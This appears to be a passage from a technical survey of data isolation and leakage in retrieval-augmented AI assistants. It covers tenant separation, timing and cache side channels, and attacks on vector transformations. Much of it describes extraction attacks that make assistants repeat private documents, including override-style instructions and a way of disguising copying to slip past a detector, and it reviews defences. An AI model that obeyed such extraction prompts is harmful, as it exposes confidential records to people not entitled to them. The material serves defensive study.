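The cheapest arrangement is a shared index in which each chunk is labeled with its tenant's name and the application filters every search by that name. Adding a tenant costs almost nothing, but any search that omits the filter covers every tenant's chunks.

A namespace is a named part of a database, and a search covers only the namespace that the application specifies. A developer who forgets to specify one will usually get an error or an empty result, so the mistake shows up in testing and leaks nothing. Some products keep a separate graph for each namespace, but others keep a single graph and automatically add a namespace filter to each search, so tenants can still be exposed to whatever a shared index leaks.

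If each tenant has its own index, one tenant's documents cannot affect another's rankings or search paths. The tenants may still share the database software, and an attacker who took it over through a flaw like ChromaToast could expose all of them. Running each tenant's database on its own machine limits such a takeover to one tenant, but the supplier then pays for capacity that sits idle at night and has hundreds of servers to patch.

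In any of these arrangements, the supplier can also encrypt each tenant's data with a separate key. Like the keys for individual users described earlier, these keys protect data on stolen disks and backups but not in a running database.

| Arrangement | Failure it contains | Main cost | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared index with labels | None, if the filter fails | A correct filter on every search | Index, word counts, database, administrators |
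| Namespace | A forgotten filter | Several searches to cover several namespaces | Database and administrators, sometimes the index |
| Index per tenant | Leaks through rankings and word counts | Memory and upkeep for each index | Database software, processor time, administrators |
| Database or machine per tenant | Takeover of one database, theft of its key | Idle capacity, many servers to patch | The operator's management system |
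| Separate encryption keys | Theft of disks or backups | Key management, and data loss if a key is lost | Whatever the tenants shared before |

None of these arrangements helps if the application picks the wrong tenant. If the supplier's application holds the keys to every database and mistakes an employee of the haulage firm for one of the company's, it will open the wrong database with a valid key. A safer design gives the application a key only after the user has logged in, and only for that user's tenant.

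Separating tenants inside a database also does not protect them from someone who controls the system that manages all the databases. Qdrant Cloud ran customers' databases in separate containers, but the intruders of November 2026 had stolen credentials from that management system.

The inefficiency of separate indexes is an old problem. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, found that most desktop search tools kept an index for each user, which they considered very secure but wasteful. On a typical Unix system, everyone can read about half of the files, so every user's index has to repeat the same information about them. If someone makes one private file public, the system has to update all of the indexes.

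The same thing happens inside a company. The twelve chunks in the previous section's example have six different lists of readers among them. To keep chunks with different readers apart, the company would need six indexes, and the purchasing question would have to search three of them. Merging the results of vector searches is easy because cosine similarity depends only on the question and the chunk. Keyword scores are harder to merge because each index has its own word counts.

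A large company may have thousands of such lists. *Index Clustering for Secure Multi-User Search* (2015) describes a compromise: grouping documents by who may search them. If a group contains documents that some of its users may not read, searches of that group's index still need a filter. For many companies, it probably makes sense to keep separate indexes for a few sensitive departments, such as HR, and a filtered index for everything else.

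### Scores and delays in a shared index

Even a filter that works perfectly can leak information through a side channel. A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as a score or a delay, that depends on hidden data. In the earlier example, a surname's weight in a keyword search fell because hidden documents contained it. Büttcher and Clarke first described this leak and showed that it can reveal exact counts.

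Their attacker can create files on the shared system and see the scores that the search gives them. The attacker makes files containing invented words that occur nowhere else. A word in one file out of $N$ has the weight $\log N$, and a word in two files has the weight $\log(N/2)$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of two test files that are otherwise alike, then

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1}=\frac{\log(N/2)}{\log N}=1-\frac{1}{\log_2 N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=2^{\,s_1/(s_1-s_2)}$$

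Scores of 10 and 9 would mean the system holds $2^{10}$, or 1,024, files. The scores also reveal the average file length. Once the attacker knows this and $N$, one more test file shows how many files contain any chosen word. An industrial spy could track chemical names this way and guess which ones a company uses in a new process.

Hiding the scores makes the attack harder but does not stop it, because the order of the results depends on the same counts. With up to 2,000 test files, Büttcher and Clarke could place a true count of 11,000 between about 10,990 and 11,111. If the system also allows searches for exact phrases, an attacker who knows a few words of a hidden file can try every possible next word and slowly recover the rest.

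The remedy was to apply the permissions before ranking, so that the search counts words only in files the user may read. This made searches 54 to 74 percent slower when a user could read every file, but 18 to 36 percent faster when a user could read only a tenth of them, because there were fewer files to score. An optimisation removed nearly all of the slowdown.

Researchers first demonstrated the attack on commercial services in 2017. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues tested it on GitHub, a site for storing program code, using data they had planted themselves. GitHub spread its users' files over many shards, which are parts of an index with separate word counts. An attacker needed a test document on each shard, and the researchers placed documents on 191 different shards in 104 hours with one account. They estimated that 191 free accounts could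 then test a million possible values on every shard in about a day. An attacker who already knew the first six and last four digits of a stored credit card number could use this to find the rest, but not to learn whose file contained it.

Elastic, whose search software GitHub used, suggested an index per tenant for small services but said this could be too expensive for large ones. Wang and colleagues proposed taking the word counts from public documents instead. When they ranked about 530,000 documents using counts from the Enron emails, average precision stayed at 0.17. That is encouraging, although precision might fall more with a better search engine.

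Those attacks could only test words the attacker had already guessed. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Zachary Espiritu and David Cash rebuilt whole records without guessing them first. PostgreSQL may look up matching rows before checking row-level permissions. A query that matches a hidden row returns nothing but takes slightly longer, because the database has to check that row. The attacker can therefore test whether any hidden identity number lies in the lower half of the possible range, then repeat the test on whichever half contains one. Finding a nine-digit number this way takes about 30 steps.

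On an invented hospital database with a million patients, this method recovered 99.99 percent of the social security numbers in two and a half hours. Espiritu and Cash then matched the numbers to ages and postcodes for a sample of 100,000 patients, reconstructing every record in about 1.3 hours. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, they used the scores from an autocomplete feature to recover every four-word sequence in 1,000 hidden emails, which took six hours and almost 32 million queries. On a smaller set of ten emails, they showed that they could join overlapping sequences to recover long stretches of text.

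These results are close to a best case for the attacker. The hospital data fit in memory, the emails did not change during the attack, and the attacker could send millions of queries directly to the database. Someone who types questions into an assistant normally sees no scores, and the time the generator takes to write an answer would probably hide a small delay in the database. Espiritu and Cash do not establish whether their attacks work through an application that allows only a few kinds of query. The risk is greater if employees or their software can query the database directly.

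A company that relies on row-level security can close the PostgreSQL leak without separating its tenants completely. Espiritu and Cash sorted each index by clinic first and rewrote the permission rule so that the database could use this order. A search then read only the entries for the doctor's own clinic. The accuracy of the attacker's test for hidden rows fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Either change alone left it at 100 percent. This fix works only for rules that can be expressed as the leading part of an index, such as "same clinic" or "same tenant". Separate indexes close the leak for any rule, but the company has to manage more of them.

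### Caches shared above the index

Two tenants with separate databases may still share a generator. A generator has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and many servers save the results in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the saved results and the answer starts sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that when the first 2,119 tokens of a prompt were already cached, a model with 7 billion parameters produced its first word after 33 milliseconds instead of 150.

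The haulage firm could use this delay to find out whether the company is thinking of ending the contract. It can load its own copy of the contract into its own assistant. If the supplier starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by the retrieved chunks, a question about notice periods produces a prompt that starts with those instructions and the termination clause. An unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently retrieved the same clause, and the company is the only other customer with that contract. For this to work, both assistants would have to split the contract in the same places and put the clause first among the retrieved chunks. After one attempt, the haulage firm would also have to wait for the cache to expire, because its own question would have filled it.

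Rebuilding an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. A common server program stores prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to get all 16 right before seeing any effect. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $10^{83}$ possible blocks. But Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a known template with one unknown field. An eight-digit account number has only $10^8$ possible values, and checking whether a particular one is in the cache takes a single request. In a RAG system, a tenant can run the same kind of check on any document that another tenant also has.

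*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found that seven providers shared prompt caches among all their customers. At least five of them then made changes. Many providers now keep a separate cache for each customer organisation, but an intermediary can undo that separation.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards its users' prompts to many model providers under its own account, so that all of these users look like one organisation to a provider. Fahey sent random prompts to three providers through separate accounts in late 2025. With direct access, no account could detect another's prompts. Through OpenRouter, every Groq reply that reported the number of cached tokens showed that Groq had reused another user's prompt, and Fireworks' response times gave strong evidence of the same thing. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider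 keys through OpenRouter.

The evidence is weaker for the third provider, OpenAI. Only 4.8 percent of its replies showed reuse across accounts, well below the 50 percent threshold Fahey had set for detection. But the prompts were random, so even a few matches are hard to explain without some sharing. The supplier of a rented assistant is in the same position as OpenRouter if it sends every customer's prompts to the generator under one account. So a company that pays for its own database should also ask whose account its prompts go through.

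Separating prompt caches is technically simple. The server finds a stored block by the hash of its text. If it includes a different secret value for each tenant when hashing the first block, and each later hash depends on the one before, tenants can't reach each other's blocks even when they send identical prompts. A company that also wants to stop its purchasing department from checking whether HR has sent a particular prompt needs a separate secret for each department.

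With a separate cache for each tenant, the server has to process common text again for each one. According to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), a separate cache for each user increased the time to the first word by 2.3 to 8.9 percent with a 13-billion-parameter model, and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one. Addagada proposes sharing the standard instructions and adding the secret at the first private block. For a prompt with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 119 private tokens, this would keep an estimated 93 percent of the time saved, though Addagada has not measured it on a real server. In a RAG system, the retrieved chunks have to count as private, because they reveal what the user asked about.

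A semantic cache finds earlier answers by comparing the embedding of a new question with those of old ones. Mixing a secret value into a hash does not change how similar the embeddings are, so it cannot separate tenants. Each tenant needs a separate index of cached questions, just as it needs one for documents. Addagada cites an attack on semantic caches that extracted between 43 and 100 percent of its targets across thirteen areas of law.

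### Moving each policy's vectors apart

Geometric access control schemes, such as Trans-RAG, build access policies into the vectors of a single index. Each policy, such as "HR documents for Germany", has its own secret transformation. A trusted server applies the transformation to document vectors before sending them to the database, and to questions from users the policy covers.

Steve Nouyep, Maxime Puys and Sébastien Salva analysed several such schemes in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*. One ingredient is a rotation $R_p$, which changes the direction of every vector under policy $p$ but keeps the angles between them. Another is an anchor $a_p$, a block of extra numbers that is the same for every document under the policy. Both the original embedding $e$ and the anchor have length 1, and the anchors of different policies are at right angles to each other. If $M$ is the size given to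 the anchor, the protected vector is

$$u_p(e)=\big[\,R_p e\,;\;M a_p\,\big]$$

Its squared length is $1+M^2$. When a question $e_q$ and a document $e$ have the same policy, the rotation leaves their dot product unchanged and the matching anchors add $M^2$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{e_q\cdot e+M^2}{1+M^2}\;\ge\;\frac{M^2-1}{M^2+1}$$

because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is never below −1. If their policies differ, the anchors add nothing, and the similarity is

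$$\frac{R_p e_q\cdot R_{p'}e}{1+M^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{M^2+1}$$

The least similar document under the right policy still ranks above the most similar one under a wrong policy if $M^2-1>1$, that is, if $M^2>2$. With $M=1.5$, $M^2$ is 2.25, so similarity is at least 1.25/3.25 (0.385) within a policy and at most 1/3.25 (0.308) across policies. With $M=1$, these limits would be 0 and 0.5, so a forbidden document could rank first.

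This guarantee covers only ranking, so if a policy covers six documents and the search returns ten, the last four will be documents under other policies. The server can prevent this by rejecting any result with a similarity below 0.385, or by checking each result's label. A very large anchor can also make the search less accurate, because the formula divides differences between documents by $1+M^2$. In a system that used cosine similarity, an anchor of a billion made the differences too small for the computer to represent, and the search found only 2 percent of the right documents.

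Rotations can separate policies without an anchor, but separation is then very likely rather than certain. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two vectors given different random rotations are almost always close to perpendicular. Their similarity is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size for $d$ dimensions, or 0.05 for 384 dimensions.

### Isolated vectors that an attacker can still decode

Nouyep, Puys and Salva distinguish four properties that such a scheme might have. Policy isolation means a search under one policy does not return documents under another. Confidentiality means someone who sees a protected vector cannot recover the original embedding. Forgery resistance means an attacker cannot construct a working query for a policy they have no right to use. Membership hiding means the host cannot tell which vectors belong to the same policy.

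The researchers tested three published methods with three encoders. Trans-RAG uses a secret rotation for each policy, adds noise and slightly distorts the result. Key-parametrised augmentation uses one rotation for all policies and separates them with anchors. Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) was designed to hide vectors from a host while keeping them searchable. It rearranges the numbers in each vector with a secret key, rescales them and adds noise. The researchers gave each policy its own DCPE key. They also tested Trans-RAG combined with the anchors.

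Every isolation method kept all forbidden documents out of the results. The corpus had 3,600 medical documents, divided evenly among nine policies. Without access control, the search returned at least one forbidden document for each of the 360 test questions, and 86 percent of all retrieved chunks were forbidden. The methods raised the share of correct documents found from 28 to 44 percent, the same share as with a filter that removed forbidden documents before the search. Each policy had 400 documents, so the search never ran out of permitted ones.

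The other three properties failed. Nouyep, Puys and Salva gave an attacker pairs of embeddings, each an original and its protected version. The attacker estimated the transformation from these pairs using least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. The table shows how many pairs the attacker needed for a search with the estimated transformation to return at least 80 percent of the correct top ten results.

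| Method | Pairs to recover embeddings (384 / 768 / 1,024 numbers) | Pairs to forge queries (384 / 768 / 1,024 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |
| Key-parametrised augmentation | 300 / 200 / 300 | 300 / 200 / 300 |
| DCPE | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with anchors | 200 / 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |

The researchers increased the number of pairs in steps of at least 100 and used one sample, so a difference between 200 and 300 pairs means little. Calculating an arbitrary rotation of vectors of 1,024 numbers exactly would take about 1,024 pairs, but 400 are enough here because text embeddings do not fill the whole space. With the largest encoder, 291 directions contained 90 percent of the variation, so the attacker could ignore most of the others. Forging a query takes more pairs because the forged query has to land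 close to the real protected vectors, which requires a more complete estimate of the transformation.

With the noise in Trans-RAG and DCPE, the recovered embeddings gave at most 86 to 93 percent of the correct results, but the noise hardly affected the number of pairs needed to reach the 80 percent threshold. The experiment did not turn the recovered embeddings into text. However, Chakraborttii and colleagues' inverter worked about as well on vectors with a rotation undone as on ordinary ones, so a recovered embedding probably reveals much the same text as an unprotected one.

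The attack assumes that a legitimate user, who may search under one policy but wants documents under another, can get pairs for the forbidden policy by colluding with the host. This is a strong assumption because the host has only the protected vectors, so someone must also know the original text behind several hundred of them. A former HR employee who kept copies of old files might know it, and so might someone who had sent HR hundreds of emails that the assistant indexed. The attacker must also be able to send a forged query vector straight to the database, bypassing the trusted server. Nouyep, Puys and Salva present the results as a test of what protection remains once an attacker has the pairs, and do not claim that such pairs are always available.

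The assumption is much weaker for key-parametrised augmentation. All policies share the same rotation, so users can learn it from pairs under their own policy, which they get through normal use. They then need only one pair from the forbidden policy to find its anchor. A company worried about its own employees therefore has good reason to prefer a separate rotation for each policy.

Finding out which vectors belong to the same policy requires no pairs. The researchers sorted the stored vectors into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and compared the groups with the real policies. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, the score was 1.00 for every method except DCPE, which scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Without the transformations, the score was about 0. Text embeddings tend to lie around a common average, and each policy's transformation moves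 that average to a different place.

This lets the host see how many documents each policy has and which policies are growing, but not the policies' names. If the host works out which group of documents belongs to HR, a sudden increase in that group might suggest that dismissals are coming. A separate namespace or index for each department would show the host the same thing, so this is mainly an argument against geometric access control for companies that chose it to hide their structure.

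Nouyep, Puys and Salva suggest that the trusted server should authenticate each transformed query, so that the database rejects queries forged by an attacker. They also suggest changing the keys regularly, which would limit how many pairs an attacker can collect under one transformation. They have not tested either measure. Changing a key means transforming and uploading every vector under that policy again, and it does not protect any old copy of the index the host has kept. Nouyep, Puys and Salva recommend considering encrypted search if the original embeddings must stay secret from the host. It is slower, but its security does not depend on preventing an attacker from learning a transformation.

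## Extracting documents through the assistant's answers

Encryption, permission checks and separate indexes do not control what the generator writes. Suppose the company gives its suppliers access to an assistant and fills its corpus with years of correspondence to help it answer questions about deliveries and invoices. The company does not want any supplier to read the letters themselves. But anyone with an account can attempt an extraction attack, which means querying the assistant so that its answers reveal the content of the corpus.

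### Finding the text and getting the model to repeat it

An extraction attack works only if the search returns private chunks and the generator repeats them. A single message has to achieve both, so Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs in two parts. One part resembles the documents the attacker wants, which brings the message's embedding close to the documents' embeddings. The other tells the generator to repeat the text it has received. The two parts can interfere because the embedding model encodes the whole message. A long instruction makes the embeddings of all the attacker's messages similar, so the search keeps returning the same chunks.

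The researchers sent 250 such messages to assistants built on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The corpus was either 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors or the Enron emails, and each message retrieved two chunks. Even when the first part of the message was random text from the web, GPT-3.5 copied at least 20 tokens in a row in response to 115 messages on the medical corpus and 116 on the emails. When the messages asked about particular diseases, the number rose to 183. Messages that imitated the words people write before a phone number or address extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails.

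The wording of the instruction made a large difference to how often the model copied text. With the smallest Llama 2 model and questions about diseases, a plain request to repeat the context led to copying in 127 of 250 cases. An instruction that also told the model to ignore its earlier commands led to copying in only 67. With no instruction, the model copied from a patient's conversation 46 times, so an ordinary question can leak text too.

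*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,165 Wikipedia articles that were too recent to be in the models' training data. It measured how much of the retrieved text reappeared in the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 80 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to 90 for the largest, and Qwen1.5-72B reached 99. Training models to follow instructions makes them useful as assistants, but it also made them leak more. Across four models tested before and after this training, the score rose by 66 points on average.

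In March 2024, they also attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose makers had uploaded their own documents. They got stored text out of nearly all of them with at most two messages each. With 100 messages, they extracted 41 percent of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3 percent of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). That is roughly 300 to 500 words per message, so even a low percentage of a large collection can be a serious leak.

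### Attacks that learn from the answers

An attacker who sends a fixed list of messages soon stops extracting anything new. In a later test on the Enron emails, the attack by Zeng and colleagues produced 525 leaked chunks, but only 56 were distinct. An adaptive attacker avoids this repetition by reading each answer before writing the next question.

RAG-Thief, which Changyue Jiang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the text it has already recovered to find more. It saves each recovered chunk, has a language model invent text that could come just before or after it, and uses the invented text as the next query. If a chunk breaks off in the middle of the haulage contract's termination clause, an invented continuation will probably be similar enough to the rest of the clause for the search to find it. Every so often, the attack sends a query on an unrelated subject to reach a new document.

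"Silent Leaks", published by Yuhao Wang and colleagues in 2025, describes an attack that doesn't instruct the assistant to repeat its documents. The attack starts with a list of terms from the assistant's field, such as "notice period" and "fuel surcharge", and asks a question about one of them that looks like a customer's. An informative answer makes the attack more likely to pick that term and similar ones again, while a refusal or an answer with no information makes it less likely to pick that term. The attacker gradually reconstructs the documents' content, mostly in the assistant's own words.

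*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) added an estimate of what the whole corpus contains. The attack collects keywords from the answers and groups those with similar meanings. The most central keyword in each group represents a subject, and the subject's weight is the group's share of all keywords collected so far. Questions about a common subject bring back more keywords on that subject, which would keep raising its weight. After each round, the attack therefore moves the weights closer together so that it also asks about rare subjects.

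To choose the next question, ALDEN starts with the heaviest subject and adds others that are as different as possible from those already chosen. This is a method from active learning, in which a program selects the examples it expects to learn most from. If $A$ is the set of subjects chosen so far and $z(a)$ is the embedding of subject $a$, the next choice is

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\notin A}\ \min_{a'\in A}\lVert z(a)-z(a')\rVert$$

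A language model drafts a question for each chosen subject, and the attack sends the draft with the highest score:

$$s_j=w_j\,(1-J_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the combined weight of the subjects in draft $j$. $J_j$ is the draft's largest overlap with any earlier question, calculated as the number of subjects the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a draft about dismissals has a weight of 0.5 but an overlap of 0.8 with an earlier question, while a draft about pensions has a weight of 0.2 and no overlap. The scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the attack uses the pensions draft.

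Lyu and colleagues compared ALDEN with five earlier attacks, including Pirates of the RAG (2024), which also builds its queries from keywords in the answers. The table shows results for 250 questions to an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and retrieved three Enron chunks for each one.

| Attack | Different chunks leaked | Pieces of personal information | Questions that leaked personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
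| Zeng and colleagues | 131 | 251 | 27.0% |
| RAG-Thief | 529 | 22 | 4.1% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 609 | 324 | 30.6% |
| ALDEN | 711 | 735 | 93.0% |

ALDEN's lead in leaked personal information is much larger than its lead in leaked chunks. The chunk counts warrant some caution because Lyu and colleagues report 1,492 leaked chunks for ALDEN, while 250 questions with three chunks each can retrieve at most 750, with repeats included in both figures. They may have counted fragments of chunks separately. Each round of the attack took about 20 to 26 seconds, and writing all 250 questions with a small commercial model cost about two cents.

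ALDEN extracted only slightly more when the researchers gave it the true distribution of subjects than when it used its own estimate. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of a corpus can therefore learn enough from the answers to search it efficiently.

### Which assistants leak most

Each of these papers used its own models, corpora and number of questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six attacks under the same conditions on 14 models and four corpora, with 200 questions per attack. They divided success into two parts. Coverage $C$ is the number of different chunks the search returned, as a share of the maximum possible. The trigger rate $T$ is the share of questions that made the model reproduce much of a retrieved chunk. The share of chunks that leaked, $L$, was close to their product:

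$$L\approx T\times C$$

On the Enron emails, the attack by Zeng and colleagues had a coverage of 87 percent with both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Gemini copied in 88.5 percent of its answers and Qwen3 in 0.5 percent. The formula predicts a leak of 77 percent for Gemini, where the measured value was 72.3 percent, and 0.4 percent for Qwen3, where it was 0.5 percent. The formula follows almost from the definitions if the questions that trigger copying find as many new chunks as the others, but it is still useful for seeing whether an attack failed at the search or at the generator.

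| Model | Zeng and colleagues | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG | Silent Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 44.4% | 88.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 3.3% | 83.2% | 15.4% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 28.4% | 73.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 70.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | 65.3% | 46.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

The table gives the share of Enron chunks that leaked, out of the most that 200 questions could have extracted. RAG-Thief extracted 64.4 percent from DeepSeek-V3, but a company that had tested the model only with the attack by Zeng and colleagues would have thought it safe. With GPT-5.1, the pattern was reversed. The wording of the attacker's instruction can matter more than the choice of model, so a test with one attack is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

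Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation between models. The newest models in the study date from late 2025. If the pattern holds, later models will leak more as they get better at following instructions, unless their developers also train them to recognise these attacks.

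Many assistants use a rewriter, a language model that turns the user's question into several better search queries. Zhang and colleagues found that it also improved badly written attack queries, so even crude attacks covered much of the corpus. A reranker, which reorders the retrieved chunks by relevance, made almost no difference. Across designs, assistants whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved documents leaked more. Companies can't easily give up this faithfulness to prevent leaks, because it reduces invented answers.

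How a company splits its documents into chunks also affects how much an attacker can extract. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found that attackers got the least from overlapping chunks of fixed length and the most, relative to the amount of text, from an index of short facts that each linked two names. The earlier *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* similarly found that models copied more when chunks ended at the end of a sentence. Splitting documents badly on purpose would be a poor defence, though, because it also makes the assistant's answers worse.

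The two comparisons seem to give conflicting results for DGEA, an attack that constructs strings of tokens whose embeddings lie far from everything it has already extracted. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, it explored the corpus better than the other published attacks, and 61 percent of the chunks it retrieved were new. In LeakDojo, its coverage was only 5 to 17 percent. DGEA did well in the benchmark only when the attacker and the assistant used the same embedding model, which may explain the difference. Keeping the embedding model private therefore gives some protection against DGEA, but not against RAG-Thief or Silent Leaks, which use natural sentences and worked about equally well with any embedding model.

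When Qi and colleagues required each new query to differ from the attacker's earlier queries, all six attacks in their benchmark found more new chunks, so none of these results is an upper limit. A simple attack aimed at random points in the embedding space rose from 57 to 72 percent new chunks, which was better than DGEA.

AI agents that store notes about earlier tasks in a searchable memory have the same weakness, because a question can retrieve a note and the agent can repeat it. Qi and colleagues call this a growing risk but leave agents to future work and do not measure how much agents' memories leak.

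### Refusing and detecting suspicious questions

The simplest defence is to instruct the generator not to reveal raw or private text from the documents. In the benchmark, this reduced copying in most attacks that openly asked for it. It had less effect on Silent Leaks, because that attack's queries look like ordinary questions rather than the suspicious requests the model is told to refuse.

A company can also have a second language model read each question and block those that seem intended to extract documents. In LeakDojo's tests on a corpus of financial questions and answers, with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator, such a detector cut the leakage under the Pirates of the RAG attack from 48.7 to 0.2 percent and under RAG-Thief from 30.3 to 2.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues then cancelled this effect by rewriting the instruction so that copying the documents looked like a step in a harmless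 reasoning task. With the detector still running, the best attack extracted 59.6 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the same attack with the ordinary instruction and no defence. (The paper compares the 59.6 percent with 7.3 percent instead, but that figure belongs to a different attack.)

Detectors have had mixed results against Silent Leaks. The benchmark's detector could not stop it, while the one in LeakDojo cut its leakage from 13.6 to 0.3 percent. LeakDojo treats every attack as a query combined with an instruction, so its version of Silent Leaks may have contained wording that revealed the attack. The language of the question also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a detector that blocked extraction attempts in English but left leakage rates of 7.5 percent for questions in Arabic and 17.5 percent for those in Swahili.

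RAG-CT looks at the search results instead of the wording. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, start from the idea that an ordinary question matches several related records about equally well, while an attempt to extract personal information matches one record much better than the rest. The system turns the similarity scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ of the retrieved chunks into shares that add up to 1, and measures how evenly they are spread with the normalised entropy $\hat H$:

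$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \hat H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

It also measures the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, and rescales it to a number $\hat M$ between 0 and 1. It blocks the question if

$$\alpha(1-\hat H)+\beta\hat M\ \ge\ \tau$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\tau$ is the threshold.

If the scores are cosine similarities, the entropy hardly changes. Three equal scores give an entropy of 1, and scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 still give 0.97, even though one is much higher than the others. Most of the detection would then depend on the margin.

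On the medical corpus, RAG-CT stopped two attacks with fixed questions from extracting any personal information. Without the defence, 69 to 75 percent of their questions had succeeded. Against RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG, at most 8 percent of questions still leaked personal information. However, Pirates of the RAG still extracted 67 different chunks from the assistant with the smallest model, compared with 212 without a defence.

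False alarms are the larger problem, and the paper does not report how often they occur. An employee who asks for the notice period in one haulage contract needs the search to single out one record, so a good search for a legitimate question may look like an attack. Lyu and colleagues also did not test RAG-CT against Silent Leaks or ALDEN, whose questions cover many subjects.

### Retrieving only close matches

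Another defence is to retrieve only chunks that are similar enough to the question. This works against attackers who send random text or constructed strings, because even the nearest chunks have low similarity to those queries. In the benchmark, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.3 greatly reduced what such attacks could retrieve. It had much less effect on RAG-Thief and Silent Leaks, whose queries had scores centred on about 0.4. A minimum of 0.5 stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked many chunks the assistant needed to answer real questions.

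One of the benchmark's measures divides the number of new chunks by the number of all chunks retrieved. If the threshold removes mostly repeats, this percentage rises although the attacker gets nothing more. This may explain why Silent Leaks' score on this measure rose from 24.5 to 31.3 percent with the threshold.

Zeng and colleagues found the same conflict between privacy and usefulness in their early tests. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the threshold reduced copying but lowered the ROUGE-L score of the assistant's ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13. The lower score probably comes from an extreme setting, because Zeng and colleagues varied the largest permitted distance from 0 to 1.2, and at 0 the system retrieves practically nothing. A moderate threshold would reduce answer quality less but allow more attacks to succeed.

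A threshold removes poor matches, while RAG-CT blocks questions with one outstanding match. An attacker can get past both defenses by asking natural questions that match several chunks fairly well.

### Summaries and output filters

To keep the generator from repeating the original text, a company can summarize that text first. Zeng and colleagues had another model reduce each retrieved chunk to what was relevant to the question. When the summary could use new wording, this roughly halved the copying in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks on the emails, however, the assistant leaked slightly more personal information than before. The attacker had asked for phone numbers, and a good summary keeps the facts the user asked for.

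Later results vary for similar reasons. Qi and colleagues found that an instruction to summarise almost eliminated copying from a Vietnamese medical corpus. In one attack, it reduced the overlap with the retrieved text from 100 to 4 percent on that corpus, but only from 61 to 36 percent on a Chinese one. Zhang and colleagues found that summarising reduced leaks but made answers less faithful to the documents. Lyu and colleagues reported that it had little effect on ALDEN, because ALDEN's questions are about particular subjects, so more of the text is relevant and survives the summary.

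An output filter compares the finished answer with the documents and blocks or edits it if they are too similar. The one in LeakDojo blocked an answer when its overlap with the retrieved text exceeded 0.5. Combined with the question detector, it cut the best disguised attack from 59.6 to 26.5 percent. This still leaves a large leak, perhaps partly because the filter compares the answer with everything retrieved, using a score that also falls when the answer contains other text. An answer that copies one of several chunks and adds other text can therefore stay below the limit, even though the attacker has obtained that chunk.

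### A filter that stops copying but lets facts through

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter filter, which they call a guard. They used the same 192 documents as in their test of missing permission labels, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers, and had people write three questions about facts in each. The attacker never saw these questions. The guard removes every run of eight words that also appears in a protected document, after undoing simple formatting changes. A guard that didn't undo these changes missed 96 to 100 percent of copied documents when the attacker had the model insert separators into the text.

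The attacker was a program that could send three queries. It based each later query on the answers it had received, including any refusals or gaps left by the guard. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the 40 documents that the search found.

| Protection | Documents copied word for word | Hidden facts recovered | Answers traceable to the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
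| Guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Guard and instruction to summarise | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Guard and permission filter | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

A document counts as copied if 20 consecutive tokens from it appear in the answers. The guard stopped all such copying, as its design almost guarantees, but the attacker still recovered 58 of the 120 hidden facts, compared with 72 without protection. Because there were only 40 documents, the 95 percent intervals are wide, at 37 to 61 percent with the guard and 46 to 73 percent without it, so it is not clear that the guard protected the facts at all. A guard that looks for eight matching words would miss a six-word sentence such as "The driver leaves on 31 May".

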